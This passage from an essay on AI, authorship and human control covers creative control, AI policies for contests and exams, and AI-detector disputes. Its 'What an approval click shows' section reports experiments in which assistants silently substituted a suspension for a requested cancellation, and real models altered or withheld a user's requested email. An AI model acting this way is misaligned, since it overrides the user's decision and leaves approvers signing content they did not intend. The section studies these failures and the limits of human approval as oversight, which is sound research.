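Cao also keeps a minimal form of tracing, which requires that someone understand the AI system's part in the work well enough for the task and be able to answer for the main choices.

The first two conditions allow the machine to influence the creator, as teachers and other artists always have, as long as she can question that influence. They also explain what can go wrong with personalisation. A program may have recorded that an artist used to like blue without responding to her reason for using or avoiding it in this picture. If it keeps offering what she liked before and she keeps accepting it, her acceptances become new evidence for the same prediction. Cao calls this a "preference-locking loop".

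The third condition deals with people who invent reasons afterwards. An artist who likes a generated picture can easily say that it is exactly what she intended. We can test her claim by asking whether the reason she gives ever led her to reject or change anything. She doesn't need to have put the reason into words at the time. A painter who can say only that "something is wrong here", but who consistently removes the same kind of thing, is acting on a reason.

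The conditions are easier to meet when a person delegates the execution of a task than when they delegate the judgement. A person who can't draw may still control an AI-generated picture by directing all its important features. Entering hundreds of prompts doesn't guarantee that control, because the person may only be reacting to whatever appears.

They are still not enough for authorship, as Cao accepts. Suppose the model's first draft of the lighthouse story is so good that Marta, after careful thought, keeps every line. She was willing and able to change it, and her reasons would have altered the draft if she had disliked anything. She has behaved like a good editor who receives an excellent manuscript, but she hasn't written the story.

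### What an approval click shows

Many systems rely on a person to approve what the machine proposes. In the debate about weapons, critics considered merely keeping an operator "in the kill chain" too weak a safeguard. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic* gives several reasons, including that operators often have little time and incomplete information, and that people tend to accept what an automated system presents.

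*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how an approved action can differ from the one a person asked for. The 360 American participants each managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with an AI assistant on a letter urging others to invest. After another investor pulled out, all the participants chose to withdraw their money and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling the investment.

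For 60 of them, the assistant instead wrote a letter that only suspended it. The full text was on the screen, but nothing drew attention to the change. Forty-five people sent this letter, seven got it corrected and sent a cancellation, and eight sent nothing. Eleven of the 45 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. On average, the group was no more inclined to think the assistant had questioned their decision than people whose assistant had obeyed.

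The eleven are the clearest evidence that people approved something they didn't want. The other 34 said they now preferred to suspend the investment. The letter may have persuaded some of them, but 26 of the 60 people who received the correct letter also ended up preferring suspension. Yang asked participants what they wanted only after they had sent the letter, so nobody knows what they understood when they clicked. The money was also imaginary, and participants couldn't edit the letter themselves. If they asked only for a change of tone, they got a tidier letter that still suspended the investment.

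The assistant in this experiment followed a script, but Yang found that real models sometimes make similar substitutions. In 90 test conversations, six models, since succeeded by newer ones, helped a simulated founder think about taking a company public. The founder decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only nine responses carried out the request. In 36, the email announced something else, such as a pause, and 45 withheld the email.

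Experts also miss mistakes in AI suggestions. In "Automation Bias in Mammography" (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group classified about 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. All of the radiologists had the scans in front of them and could check the suggestions against them.

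Counting approvals can also be a misleading way to measure oversight. In "Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice" (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its programming agent let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often. They may have been supervising it better with fewer approvals, though an interruption doesn't prove that the user noticed the right problem.

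This counts against the idea that an act is human because a human was in the loop. The people in Yang's experiment performed their own action when they sent their letters. But anyone who overlooked the change did not intentionally suspend the investment, just as the customer who dictated her letter did not intentionally write "value" for "valve". An approver who reads and understands every word adopts the content without having thought of it, like the customer who carefully accepts her agent's settlement.

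Yang recommends that an assistant disclose any important departure from the user's instructions outside the document and ask for separate approval. However, participants were less likely to send a letter when the assistant raised the issue openly. In four other versions of the experiment, the assistant either challenged the decision or asked whether the participant wanted its opinion before it wrote anything. Only 47% to 61% of participants then sent a letter, compared with 88% when the assistant just obeyed, though every letter they sent was a real cancellation.

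### Whether anyone can test for tracking

Critics can object that tracking is too vague to test. If Leila's agent books a flight with a nine-hour stopover, its developer can always say that her comfort wasn't a "relevant" reason. "Reason" is also ambiguous, since it can mean what a person cares about or what she ought to care about. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tried to remove an ambiguity in the account to make it easier for designers to apply.

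Testers can avoid much of the vagueness by listing the relevant reasons beforehand. For a travel agent, the list might include price, arrival time, length of journey and the purpose of the trip. Testers could then run hundreds of simulated bookings, change one item at a time and count how often the purchase changes as it should. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system needn't respond perfectly, and that the required reliability depends on its purpose. People may still disagree about which reasons the agent should respond to, but they can debate this openly before anyone buys a ticket.

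A test like this covers only the reasons somebody thought of. It wouldn't reveal how the agent treats Leila's refusal to fly with an airline that once broke her father's wheelchair. It suits creative work even less, because some of the reasons don't exist when the test begins. Cao suggests that researchers study version histories and rejected drafts, but offers no scale for measuring control.

### What ordinary users need to understand

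The other common objection is that tracing asks too much of ordinary people. Leila can't be expected to understand how a language model works.

Tracing doesn't require Leila to understand the system, because the person who understands it and answers for it may work for the company that runs it. This is a good reply if the aim is to ensure that somebody is in control, but it is less helpful for attribution. If only an engineer in another country understands what the agent will do with Leila's money, the company may control the purchase well, but that gives us little reason to call the purchase hers.

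A better reply is that Leila needs to understand only what matters for the task. She needs to know how much the agent can spend, what information it can't see and when it will ask her before acting, which a company could explain in three sentences. Cao similarly thinks that artists don't need to know the mathematics of machine learning if they can interpret, judge and redirect what a system produces.

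Designers have a duty to make it easy for users to find out whether a system will let them do their job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airline pilots, who rely on systems that steer them away from collisions. Pilots should check before take-off that this equipment will let them do their job, but they depend on engineers and inspectors for most of what they know about it. If the equipment's makers leave a pilot no practical way to check, the makers may be responsible for an accident.

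Sometimes it is easier to change the agent's surroundings than to teach its user. If a self-driving car copes badly with cyclists, engineers can make it safer by giving it a separate lane. Similarly, Leila could give her agent a prepaid card with £250 on it. She would then know the most it could spend without having to understand how it compares prices, although it could still spend the full £250 on a flight that lands after the wedding.

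## Rules for AI use in contests and exams

Leila's prepaid card limited her agent in a way anyone could check. Contest and exam organizers want limits like that too, but first they have to decide which part of the task the entrant must do personally. Several sports had rules on this long before language models existed, and the rules differ from sport to sport.

### Sports that already share work with machines

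The FIA, motor sport's world governing body, requires in its Formula One *Sporting Regulations* (2026) that "The driver must drive the F1 Car alone and unaided." Nobody could obey this literally, since the cars have power steering and engineers talk to the drivers by radio. In 2016 the FIA read the rule strictly enough to stop engineers from coaching drivers. At that year's British Grand Prix, Nico Rosberg's team told him how to deal with a gearbox fault, and the stewards added ten seconds to his time, so he lost second place. The FIA lifted most of the radio restrictions later that month.

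The current dispute in Formula 1 is about software that adjusts how much power the battery contributes during a lap. Under the 2026 rules, almost half of a car's power can come from its electrical system. Waterworth (2026), in *F1 drivers fear losing control to ‘AI’ power units*, explains that a little wheelspin or a small change in throttle can affect how much power is left later in the lap. At the Belgian Grand Prix, Oscar Piastri lost time on the straights to his teammate Lando Norris and complained of "qualifying grids decided by computers behaving or misbehaving". Norris said that drivers could influence the power, but that the effects were often out of proportion to what they did.

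Hunt (2026), in *F1 Drivers Lose Control*, argues that the software breaks the "unaided" rule. That seems too strong. The program doesn't steer, brake or choose the car's line through a corner, so Piastri still drove his own lap, and handling a car at the limit of its grip is the skill the rule most plausibly protects. Hunt's complaint about credit is better. The program responds to what the driver does but doesn't reliably give him what he wants, and a starting grid that depends partly on its predictions is a poorer measure of who drove best.

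Qué!'s *Polémica por los motores de la F1* (2026) reports that the FIA's Nikolas Tombazis answered that banning the algorithms would be worse. *FIA announces 60/40 F1 engine power split pushed back to 2028* (2026) reports that a change to make the cars less dependent on electrical power has been delayed by a year to 2028. Under that change, 60% of the power would come from the engine and 40% from the battery.

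Solo ocean races allow a machine to steer. Charlie Dalin won the Vendée Globe, a non-stop race around the world, in January 2025 after almost 65 days alone at sea, and an autopilot had to steer while he slept. The general rules of sailing require the crew to supply the power that moves a boat's sails and rudder, but organisers of solo races make an exception for autopilots. The autopilot is a necessity in the strict sense, except that every entrant needs it.

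The exception is limited. Dalin sailed an IMOCA boat, which has foils that lift the hull partly out of the water. The class rules don't let a computer adjust the foils, so the skipper has to set them and judge how hard to push the boat. The race also forbids experts on shore from planning a skipper's route, though skippers may run routing software on board. These rules protect seamanship, meaning the choice of route, sails and risk, and keep costs down. People accept that Dalin sailed around the world even though an autopilot held the rudder, but they would hardly say that a racing driver had driven the race if software had steered the car.

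The rules of chess require players to choose their own moves. The laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, forbid players to use notes, advice or any outside source of information during a game, so using an engine is illegal even if it is weaker than the player. But a blind player may have an assistant who announces the opponent's moves, makes the player's moves on the opponent's board and records the moves, as long as the player decides what to play.

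In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move. The game's international federation allows engines, partly because nobody could stop players from using them at home. Players compete on how well they direct and question their engines, although most top-level games now end in draws.

### Programming and mathematics contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, allows pens, rulers and compasses but no calculators or computers. A programming contest can't ban computers, so its organisers have to choose which other aids to ban. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), three students share one computer without internet access and may consult printed notes.

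In September 2024, Codeforces, a website where people compete from home, prohibited competitors from using AI to solve the problems but let them use it to translate a problem into their own language or to complete minor bits of code. Competitors have to devise the algorithm and write its core logic themselves. This rule fits the essential skill better than the ICPC's does, because typing details such as closing brackets isn't an important part of programming well. It is also much harder to enforce, since the same program can complete a line of code or solve the whole problem, and no official is there to watch.

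At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems in an experiment run alongside the contest, while the best human team solved 11. The humans kept their medals because the contest is meant to measure what students can do. A reader of a research paper, by contrast, usually wants to know whether the theorem is true and why it matters, and may not care whether the author could have proved it unaided.

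### A conference that asks authors to explain

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors use AI freely for its 2027 meeting. The organisers write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. They worried about the number and quality of submissions, and about speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own papers.

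They responded by experimenting with several rules. Every listed author must be human, and nobody may be an author on more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, partly so that authors have to stand behind their work. Authors must disclose any substantive use of AI. Reviewers may also use AI, but should explain how.

STOC's most unusual requirement is a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the paper. The *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and the editing but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but if they do and the talk is poor, they may reject the paper without considering its technical merits.

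Despite the rules, STOC listed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and more than the 1,200 to 1,600 its committee had thought reasonable to expect. Acceptance decisions come out in February 2027, so it is too early to know how much the videos help.

Being able to explain a proof doesn't show that one found it, since lecturers often explain theorems that other people proved. In autumn 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson describes how Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, studied the proof with other experts and an AI model. She then gave two well-received talks on it, and Aaronson thinks she probably understands it as well as anyone. She would easily pass STOC's test,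 but she doesn't claim to have discovered the proof.

Explaining the work is also not necessary for authorship. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with formulas that he often left unproved, and other mathematicians spent decades working out why they were true. Someone with severe paralysis might prove a theorem but be unable to give a talk. STOC lets authors ask for exceptions to its policies, but they have to justify the request to the committee chair.

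A failure to explain is better evidence. If an author can't say why her proof needs its second lemma, she probably didn't think of the lemma. But she has weeks to prepare her video and can read from a script, and nobody can question her while she talks. Suppose Ana spends a year proving a theorem, while Ben gives the same problem to a language model and spends a month studying its answer. They could give almost identical talks. To tell them apart, a reviewer would need to see their drafts or ask them about ideas that failed, and even then Ben might have read about those in the model's log.

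The mathematician Giovanni Mongardi thinks this makes it impossible to claim authorship of any results when AI can prove them. In a comment that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted on Mastodon, he compares Ben's method to buying a finished paper and learning its contents. He was replying to Dolores-Cuenca (2026), who warned in *A new type of paper mill* that a company could use AI to find and solve mathematical problems on a large scale. Paper mills already sell fake research to scientists.

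Mongardi's comparison seems right about authorship, since neither Ben nor the buyer found the proof, but it is less convincing as a reason to treat them alike. The buyer conceals who did the work, while Ben could say openly that a model proved the theorem and that he checked and explained it. He might also deserve credit for choosing the problem. The conclusion also goes too far, because Ana did prove her theorem, even if outsiders find that hard to verify.

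In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes to avoid the question by subtracting everything in a paper that standard AI tools could have produced, "even if a human happened to perform that component manually". Credit would go to what remains, such as choosing the problem or making a decisive observation. This could help a hiring committee see what a mathematician can add to the tools everyone has. But it fails as an account of whose work it is, because Ana's proof would stop counting as her contribution once a new model could reproduce it.

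STOC's video makes more sense if "author" means someone who will answer for the paper and can discuss it than if it means whoever found the proof. The organisers want a useful meeting, and a speaker who understands an AI's proof helps more than one who found a proof but can't explain it.

### Readers and scribes in English exams

School exams need stricter rules because they are meant to show what the candidate can do. In England, exam boards must make reasonable adjustments for disabled candidates, but the regulator, Ofqual, can set limits so that a grade still shows the relevant skill. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the main exam boards, turns these limits into detailed rules for schools.

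In a paper that tests reading, such as part of GCSE English Language (an exam that pupils usually take at 16), JCQ doesn't allow a person to read the text to the candidate, because a person may interpret the text while reading it. If a character says "I never said she stole it", a reader who stresses "she" tells the candidate that somebody else may be the thief. A candidate who qualifies for help may use a computer reader. A simple one only pronounces the words, so the candidate still has to work out what they imply.

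This makes sense if the essential skill is understanding written English, but not if it is turning letters into sounds. In England's phonics check, six-year-olds read 40 words aloud, some of them invented, and a computer reader would do the entire test for them. The rule also depends on the computer not interpreting the text. Newer AI voices vary their emphasis according to what a sentence seems to mean, so they could give the same hints as a person. Exam boards would do better to specify a voice that reads flatly than to rely on whether the reader is a person or a machine.

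Under JCQ's rules, a scribe writes down exactly what the candidate dictates and may not suggest anything. When an exam has separate marks for spelling, the candidate can earn them only by spelling the words out. For the same reason, a candidate who types must normally have the spelling checker and predictive text switched off, unless she has permission to use a scribe or speech recognition. In that case, examiners know not to give her credit for the software's spelling.

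None of these arrangements lets another person or a program compose an answer for the pupil. For coursework, which pupils write with less supervision, JCQ's guidance "AI Use in Assessments" allows some use of AI if the assessment's rules permit it and the pupil acknowledges it. But the examiner can't give a pupil marks for a paragraph ChatGPT wrote, even if she avoids cheating by labelling it as ChatGPT's. JCQ thus treats honesty and authorship as separate requirements, a distinction that Mongardi's comparison blurs.

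### Students accused of using AI

Judges have begun to hear disputes between schools and students over whether AI wrote something. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), the parents of a pupil at Hingham High School in Massachusetts sued over his punishment for a history project. Pupils could use AI to find topics and sources, but he and a partner had copied text from a Grammarly AI tool, including references to books that didn't exist. The school gave him a zero for parts of the project and a Saturday detention, and let him start again.

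The parents argued that the school's handbook had no rule against AI. They asked a federal court to order the school to change their son's grade and clear his record while the case continued, and the judge refused in November 2024. The judge found that the pupil had received enough warning, since the class had discussed the use of AI and copying text without attribution is dishonest whether a person or an AI wrote it. The school also had good evidence, because a detector had flagged the work and the document's history showed that the pupil had spent about 52 minutes on it, while most of his classmates spent seven to nine hours. The judge decided only that the parents were unlikely to win, so this was not a final ruling on their claims.

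Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, won his dispute with the university after a history professor accused him of submitting an AI-written essay. Turnitin, a program that many universities use to check essays, had reportedly given the essay an AI score of 100%, but *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat* reports that the university's violation report didn't explain how the program reached that score. Newby said that his disabilities and related tutoring had shaped his writing style, according to Newsday. The university had ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and had rejected his appeal.

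In January 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber ruled that Adelphi's decisions against Newby were "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear his record, according to the Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026). *AI and plagiarism in higher education*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, explains that Adelphi had ignored Newby's evidence and so denied him a meaningful appeal, although it had promised students a fair process in its code of conduct.

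Some reports made the ruling sound stronger than it was. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court had found he did not use AI to cheat. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) attributed the words "completely false" to the judge, though other reports attribute them to Newby, describing the charge. The passages these sources quote from the ruling show that the university had no proper basis for its finding. That was enough for Newby to win, but it is not a finding that he wrote every sentence.

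Plagiarism Today notes that American courts have usually been reluctant to overturn such decisions. Steptoe contrasts Newby's case with *Yang v. Neprash*, in which a federal court sided with the University of Minnesota after it expelled a doctoral student, Haishan Yang, over alleged AI use in an exam. His professors had compared his answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions instead of relying on a detector. This comparison is stronger evidence than an unexplained score because the student can see and dispute it, but two people who learned from the same textbook may also write similar answers.

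The document history in *Harris* was better evidence than a detector or a comparison because it recorded how the pupil worked, which the other two methods can only infer from the finished text. The history isn't conclusive, since someone might write an essay by hand and type it up in 52 minutes, but invented books are much harder to explain innocently.

### How often detectors are wrong

AI detectors look for patterns that are more common in AI text than in human writing. Jonathan Bailey, a plagiarism consultant quoted in The College Fix's *Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit*, calls such programs "black boxes". Detectors usually give a teacher only a number, whereas a teacher who suspects ordinary plagiarism can show the student the essay beside its source.

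In "GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers" (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven early AI detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they rarely made this mistake with essays by American schoolchildren. This is probably because the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller range of words.

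Some detectors have since become much better. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested several and found that the best, Pangram, made almost no errors on longer passages. But a detector with a low average error rate can still make more errors on a particular group's writing, and researchers have studied second-language writers much more than autistic or dyslexic ones.

Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays with a detector that catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

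| Essays written by AI | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged students who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 90 | 9 | about 9% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 9 | about 10 | about 52% |

Both rows use the same detector, but when cheating is rare, about half the students it flags did nothing wrong. Vanderbilt University made a similar calculation before it switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023. It had checked 75,000 papers the year before, so an error rate of 1% would have meant about 750 false accusations.

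These errors hurt the student most. Newby's mother told Newsday that the family had spent a six-figure sum on the case because a second accusation could have led to his expulsion. Few families can afford that. An accused student also has to prove that he didn't use AI, which is hard in the same way that it was hard for Blake Leeper to prove his blades gave him no advantage. It would be fairer if the university had the burden of proof and treated a detector's score as a reason to ask questions.

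Even a perfect AI detector would not determine authorship. If a student had AI plan her argument and then wrote every sentence herself, the detector would correctly classify the essay as human writing. It might also correctly flag AI text in the essay of a dyslexic student who worked out the whole argument himself and used permitted software to tidy his sentences. Whether either student did something wrong depends on what the assignment was testing.

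### One student and two tests

Callum is 16 and dyslexic. He can write single words legibly, but in longer pieces his spelling gets so bad that examiners can't follow what he wrote. He has two tests. One is a history essay in which spelling isn't marked. In the other, a teacher reads out twenty words and he has to write a sentence containing each, but only the spelling of those twenty words is marked.

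He could use any of four aids: dictation software, a spelling corrector, an AI outline or a complete AI draft. In the spelling test, the outline and the draft leave out the twenty words, so he has to fill them in. As with Gareth, the dyslexic writer in the essay contest, the baseline is how he would perform without the effects of dyslexia.

| Aid and test | Could he not take part without it? | Does it take him past his baseline? | Who makes the choices being tested? | Verdict |
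|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation, history | Yes, he needs it or something similar | Hardly | Callum | Allow |
| Dictation, spelling | No | Yes | The software | Refuse |
| Spelling correction, history | He needs this or dictation | Hardly | Callum | Allow |
| Spelling correction, spelling | No, he can take the test but may do badly | Yes, if it corrects everything | The software | Refuse |
| AI outline, history | No | Yes, unless he already plans very well | Partly the AI system | Refuse |
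| AI outline, spelling | No | No | Callum | Harmless |
| AI draft, history | No | Yes, unless he already writes very well | The AI system | Refuse |
| AI draft with gaps, spelling | No | No | Callum | Harmless |

Every verdict reverses between the two tests because the essential skill changes, even though Callum, his dyslexia and the software stay the same. The history test assesses planning and argument, so an AI draft would do the tested work for him. In the spelling test, the sentences are only there to contain the words being tested, so using AI to draft them doesn't replace the essential skill. If a teacher applied a single rule allowing or banning AI to both tests, it would be wrong for one of them.

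The criteria also don't carry equal weight. Suppose a spelling corrector fixed only the mistakes caused by Callum's dyslexia and left those he would have made without it. The advantage criterion would count this as fair because the corrector wouldn't take him past his baseline. But his mark would still reflect the corrector's spelling instead of his own. When a disability affects the very skill that a test measures, using the usual baseline defeats the purpose of the test, so the authorship criterion works better. Necessity matters mainly in deciding whom an organiser must help, so nobody should have to show a need for a harmless aid like the draft with gaps.

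Several GCSE history papers in England reserve a small share of the marks for spelling, punctuation and grammar. If Callum dictates his answers, an examiner can credit his argument and withhold the spelling marks unless he spells the words out for a scribe. This is better than refusing him dictation, because he loses only the marks for something he didn't do.

An exam board might claim that neat handwriting is an essential part of history, as the golf tour claimed that walking was essential to golf. That claim isn't very credible if the board has never awarded a mark for handwriting and prints its own sample answers in type. How a board awards marks won't settle every case, though. Teachers disagree in good faith about whether planning an essay under time pressure is part of history or only a feature of history exams.

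### Four kinds of rule

Once organisers know what they want to test, they still have to choose a rule that people will follow.

| Rule | Fairness | Enforceability | Cost to disabled entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Everyone faces the same limit, but honest entrants lose to undetected cheats | Good in a supervised room, poor at home | High unless the rule makes exceptions, and asking for one can reveal a disability |
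| Disclosure | Judges can allow for the help, but only if entrants are truthful | Weak, because it relies mainly on honesty | Usually low, though an entrant may have to reveal a disability or face prejudice |
| Separate category | People compete with others who use similar help | Only as good as the ban in the human category | High if organisers put people who need an aid in the machine category |
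| Oral check | Tests understanding, but favours confident speakers | Good if someone asks live questions, weaker with a recording | High for people who find speech difficult, unless they can answer in another way |

Bans work best where officials can watch. Critics usually object that a ban also removes harmless help, such as a dictation program. Organisers can avoid this by banning functions instead of technologies, as chess rules do when they let an assistant move a player's pieces. A ban on "AI" is a poor substitute because speech recognition is AI, and a disabled candidate shouldn't have to argue about what counts as AI before she can use dictation.

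Disclosure has become more common in research. The organisers of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited AI-generated text in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). De Bie's survey, *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), suggests that many mathematicians will disclose AI use voluntarily. It covered 152 new papers in two fields from one week in September. In 53, the authors reported using AI for the mathematics. Another 85 had no statement, so readers couldn't tell whether the authors had used AI. De Bie sensibly recommends that authors who used no AI say so too.

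In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) shows how such a rule can fail. He reviewed 42 papers for SODA, a leading algorithms conference that required authors to disclose AI use. At least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. One got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages, though its later proofs had no substance. Another was submitted by people who admitted that they had never read it and were testing whether AI papers could get past human reviewers. The policy was so vague that Kretschmer calls it "effectively useless", and authors who broke it rarely faced discipline.

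Kretschmer concludes from this that journals and conferences should require detailed disclosures, although critics could conclude that disclosure only burdens honest people. A clear rule gives organisers grounds to punish a false statement even when they can't prove who wrote each sentence. Huiberts, in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, objects that a line naming the model that proved three lemmas credits it without describing a method, and thinks a full section should explain how the authors used it. Such a section would help readers judge authorship by showing who suggested the approach and who noticed the mistakes, but it wouldn't help an examiner whose pupil was supposed to do the work herself.

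Separate categories suit activities in which working with AI is a skill worth testing, as it is in correspondence chess. The human category still needs a ban on AI, since cheats can enter it and winning there may bring more prestige. Separate categories could also be unfair to disabled people. If organisers defined the AI category by technology, Callum would have to compete against people who had a language model write their essays, just because he dictated his. Prize rules that exclude a whole book for one use of a chatbot also judge the entry by the technology used. Organisers should ask what the program contributed before they decide where an entry belongs.

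Oral checks are the most promising way to deal with work done at home, but they take time. A teacher who questions 30 pupils for ten minutes each needs five hours. She could instead question a few pupils chosen at random, along with anyone whose work raises doubts. If she let a detector choose, autistic pupils and second-language writers might be questioned more often than others, which random selection avoids.

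Another objection is that essays don't test fluent speech. A pupil who stammers or freezes under pressure may know her essay thoroughly and still look guilty. Schools can let such pupils answer in writing, in sign language or through a communication device, with extra time and with any sentence prediction switched off. The questions should also be about the work, such as "Why did you put the naval race before the alliances?", which lets Callum show his reasoning. Asking him whether he used AI mainly tests whether he looks nervous.
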